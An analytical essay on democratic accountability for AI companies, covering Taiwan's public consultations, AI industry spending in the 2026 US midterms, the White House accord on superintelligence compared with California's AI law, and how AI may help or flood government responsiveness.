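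Taiwan has come closest to connecting such discussions to lawmaking. In 2015 its government consulted the public on how to regulate Uber through Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's statements and software groups those who agree. It then adopted rules broadly in line with what participants had supported. In March 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 people chosen at random, and about 450 of them discussed online scams in small groups. That summer the legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers. Officials already wanted to stop the scams, so the discussions may have added support for the law rather than the idea for it. The government did not have to accept the outcome of either consultation.

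AI companies, too, have consulted the public without committing to act on the results. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme paid ten teams to design ways for people to help shape AI. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed some of the teams and found that they shared assumptions they rarely stated. Moats and Ganguly suggest looking for other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the industry. Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on Claude's principles, but their answers were not binding either, as Lovely objected.

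Before consulting the public, a company could promise to adopt any principle that two-thirds of participants support, or to publish its reasons for refusing. Keeping the promise would still be up to the company, but outsiders could see whether it did.

### The money in the November 2026 elections

Voting gives the public a stronger way to decide, and in 2026 the AI industry spent heavily to influence elections. Two networks of political groups led the spending. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

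| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Main backers | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it mostly backed candidates in safe seats. If 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without its help and the other eight had a 50% chance, we would expect about 42 of them to win anyway. The group lost the only competitive general-election race it entered, for a Senate seat in South Carolina.

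Its main success came in June, when it spent $8 million to oppose Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million on the other side. The victory also prompted a backlash from OpenAI's employees, after which Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation.

The spending made it harder for voters to judge the dispute over AI. Leading the Future planned advertisements about popular subjects such as the economy and immigration, even if that meant leaving AI out, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A voter could help elect the industry's preferred candidate without knowing that the campaign had anything to do with AI. The two networks disagree about regulation, but both rely largely on money from people who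 profit from AI.

Money does not guarantee loyalty either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state regulations that the group's donors oppose. Donors may still get what they want if their money buys access, because blocking a bill in Congress takes far fewer allies than passing one.

### Did AI sway votes?

Analysts disagree about whether the public can hold AI's owners and users to account, partly because pollsters asked different questions. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, put the share of voters who named AI as the issue that mattered most at 1%, the lowest of any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Free Press Journal, *How Backlash Against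 AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*). Both figures can be right, because a voter can name only one top issue but several major factors.

If AI led 1% of the electorate to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by two percentage points, which could decide a close race. But voters who name AI as their top issue might have chosen the same candidate anyway, and Democrats won many of their races by wide margins. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

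Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) takes the other side, arguing that anger about data centres added to wider anger about prices. But it acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, perhaps because Republicans had turned against data centres too. That explanation is plausible but hard to test, since the same result would be consistent with data centres swaying no voters.

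The public decided most clearly in local contests where people voted directly on data centres. By the count that Mills uses, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 such contests. Both Democratic and Republican areas voted for restrictions. But these votes were about where companies may build, not what their models may do, and a company can move a data centre to another state or country. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia.

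### What the White House accord requires

Five weeks before the election, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding", but it has no legal weight (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). Under the accord, each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor should assess them. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed.

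The accord sets no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). No public authority receives the reports. In Bovens's terms, the forum is inside the company. Independent directors can dismiss a chief executive, but they answer to shareholders, and at Meta the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the shareholder votes.

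In December the companies agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. They are also due to hire their auditors by the end of the year, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies agreed these dates with a government task force whose vice chairs include Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Anthropic over military use of Claude. The government therefore oversees the accord partly through someone who buys the companies' products.

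California's law is a useful comparison because it covers some of the same companies and risks.

| | White House accord (2026) | California's law (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yes, but with no rule on who chooses the auditor | Not required, though companies must disclose their use of outside evaluators |
| Who receives reports | A committee of the company's board | The public, and a state office for critical incidents |
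| Deadline for reporting an incident | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation, if the state's attorney general sues |

California's law is stronger than the accord on everything except audits, but its $1 million penalty is small for these companies. OpenAI's revenue was nearing $70 billion a year in September, or about $1 million every seven and a half minutes. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company that builds an equally capable model with less computing can fall outside it.

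The accord suggests that it may one day make sense to turn its steps into law. Hashim expects Congress to pass tough standards, with mandatory testing, in the first months of 2027. Democrats may hold 56 Senate seats and would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Trump, who has argued for months that companies should police themselves, would also have to sign the bill.

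### Responsive government or flooded institutions?

AI could also change how well governments hear the public and carry out its wishes. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andrew Hall makes the hopeful case that AI could explain policy to voters, and that AI delegates could follow council meetings, claim benefits for people and track what representatives do between elections. His best evidence predates AI. Where American newspapers covered politics more, voters knew more about their candidates and legislators worked harder.

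Hall acknowledges the obstacles, several of which came up in Hall's own lab. AI models in Japan recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read the party's website but little from established newspapers. Slightly rewording a shareholder proposal could reverse an AI's advice on how to vote. When Hall asked a group of AI agents to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing done. AI companies also own the delegates, so a citizen might have to complain about a company through its own product.

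In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues expect the same tools to damage government. Officials have limited time to read what the public sends them, and they have often treated a well-written letter as a sign that the writer cares about the subject and understands it. When anyone can produce such a letter in seconds, officials lose that signal, even if every letter is honest and comes from a real person. If they use AI to cope, important judgements move into systems that outsiders cannot easily examine. The company that trained the AI also gains influence over public decisions, because the model reflects the company's values.

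A hypothetical public consultation shows how the two predictions fit together. An agency used to receive 1,000 comments, and its staff read them all. Of these, 100 contained something the staff did not know. With AI's help, the public now sends 20,000 comments, of which 150 contain something new. Hall is right that the public now has more to tell the agency. But if the staff still read only 1,000 comments, chosen at random, they will see only about seven or eight of the useful ones. If AI sorts the comments perfectly, they will see all 150. If it ranks one group's complaints too low, the staff and the people who complained may never find out.

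So the result depends on whether outsiders can check how the AI sorts comments. An agency could publish the comments and the sorting instructions, and have staff read a random sample of the comments the AI rejected. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend keeping records of how AI contributes to decisions and buying AI from several suppliers. Neither side has yet measured whether AI makes a government more or less responsive overall. Hall offers small experiments and a research agenda, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues offer a theory with examples.

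### The weakest part, and how to test it

Having decisions carried out is the weakest of the four parts. People can discuss AI productively when somebody organises the discussion, and they can vote against what they dislike, but at the federal level the clearest response so far is an accord that nobody can enforce. Weak disclosure makes this worse, because voters cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise if only its directors see the audit.

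This judgement could change soon. The Congress elected in November does not sit until January, so the lack of a federal law is not yet evidence that it will ignore voters. The first test is whether it passes a law that sends audit reports to a public body and lets that body impose penalties large enough to deter violations. A harder test will come when a leading company breaks that law and the government must decide whether to punish a supplier it depends on.

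Governments could choose some public consultation questions at random and promise in advance to adopt the participants' answer or publish reasons for rejecting it. Comparing those questions with the rest would show whether the promise changes policy and whether people put more effort into their answers when they know the answers count.

Researchers could estimate how many AI incidents companies fail to disclose by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose companies report 20 incidents in a year, outsiders independently find ten, and four appear on both lists. The companies have reported four of the ten that outsiders found, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 50, and 30 went unreported. The true number would probably be higher, because incidents that are easy for outsiders to find are also easy for companies to notice.
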